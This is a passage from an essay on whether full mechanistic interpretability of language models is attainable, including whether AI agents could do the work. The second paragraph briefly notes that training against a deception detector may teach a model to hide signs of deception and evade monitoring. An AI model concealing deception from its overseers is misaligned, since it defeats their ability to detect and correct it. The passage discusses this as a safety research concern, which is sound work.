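In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) defends the pursuit of full explanations against those who have moved away from it. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A full explanation is more like a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the program as it runs and can reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. He also argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will fail, including in future models that differ greatly from current ones.

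A related argument in the comments is that developers who rely on a partial signal, training a model until a detector stops finding signs of deception, may teach it to hide those signs. A fuller explanation might let them correct the cause instead, and might be harder for the model to evade. This is a reason to want such an explanation, but it doesn't make one more attainable.

Gao cites OpenAI's sparse models as evidence of progress. Their circuits need only about half a dozen attention channels and neurons for behaviours roughly as complex as indirect object identification. He hopes to build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and use what he learns from it to approach GPT-2. But he acknowledges that full understanding may be impossible, and that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests so far.

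A commenter on Gao's post argued that the goal is unattainable even if people only want to answer one question at a time. To be certain of any answer, they would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that invalidates it, which requires knowing about the rest of the model. Strong but fallible evidence would be easier to obtain, although the commenter thinks self-repair and attention heads that suppress the right answer make even that difficult.

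Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might find a valid explanation for every small region of the data without finding one that covers all the regions. Burnston's contextualism allows for this, but full localisation would also require a rule that connects the regions.

Interest in fuller explanations continues. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring Goodfire or working with it, and that its chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's research but compares it with the field's original aims, which included predicting harmful behaviour before anyone observes it. Even if a description of a neuron works well on ordinary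 text, it may be inadequate for that purpose.

### Whether AI agents could do the work

Many people who still want full explanations hope that AI will do most of the work. Cammarata wants experiments "at agentic scale", and DeepMind's team reports that agents can already run some investigations. If the main obstacle is the number of parts, agents could make a large difference, because they can describe millions of neurons in parallel.

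*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training an AI assistant to understand another model. In one version, an encoder compresses the model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder has to predict the model's behaviour from that list alone. People can then ask the decoder questions and inspect the concepts behind its answers. The post argues that a large enough assistant, trained on enough data, should come to understand the model completely, even though no person does.

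This would change what counts as success, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle is about what people can understand, and here people would understand only the answers to their questions. Those answers may be adequate for prediction, since people can check them against the model's behaviour. They are less adequate for ruling out a rare behaviour. Training an assistant to make good predictions on ordinary text barely rewards it for learning about a behaviour that occurs once in ten million tokens, and people can't easily check its claim that the behaviour is absent.

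Extra labour also helps less with testing interactions between parts than with describing the parts. A million agents could describe a million times as many neurons as one agent in the same time. But each head added to a circuit doubles the number of subsets in a full completeness test, and $2^{20}$ is about a million, so the million agents could fully test a circuit with only about twenty more heads than one agent could. To test much larger circuits, they would have to find rules that make most of those tests unnecessary.
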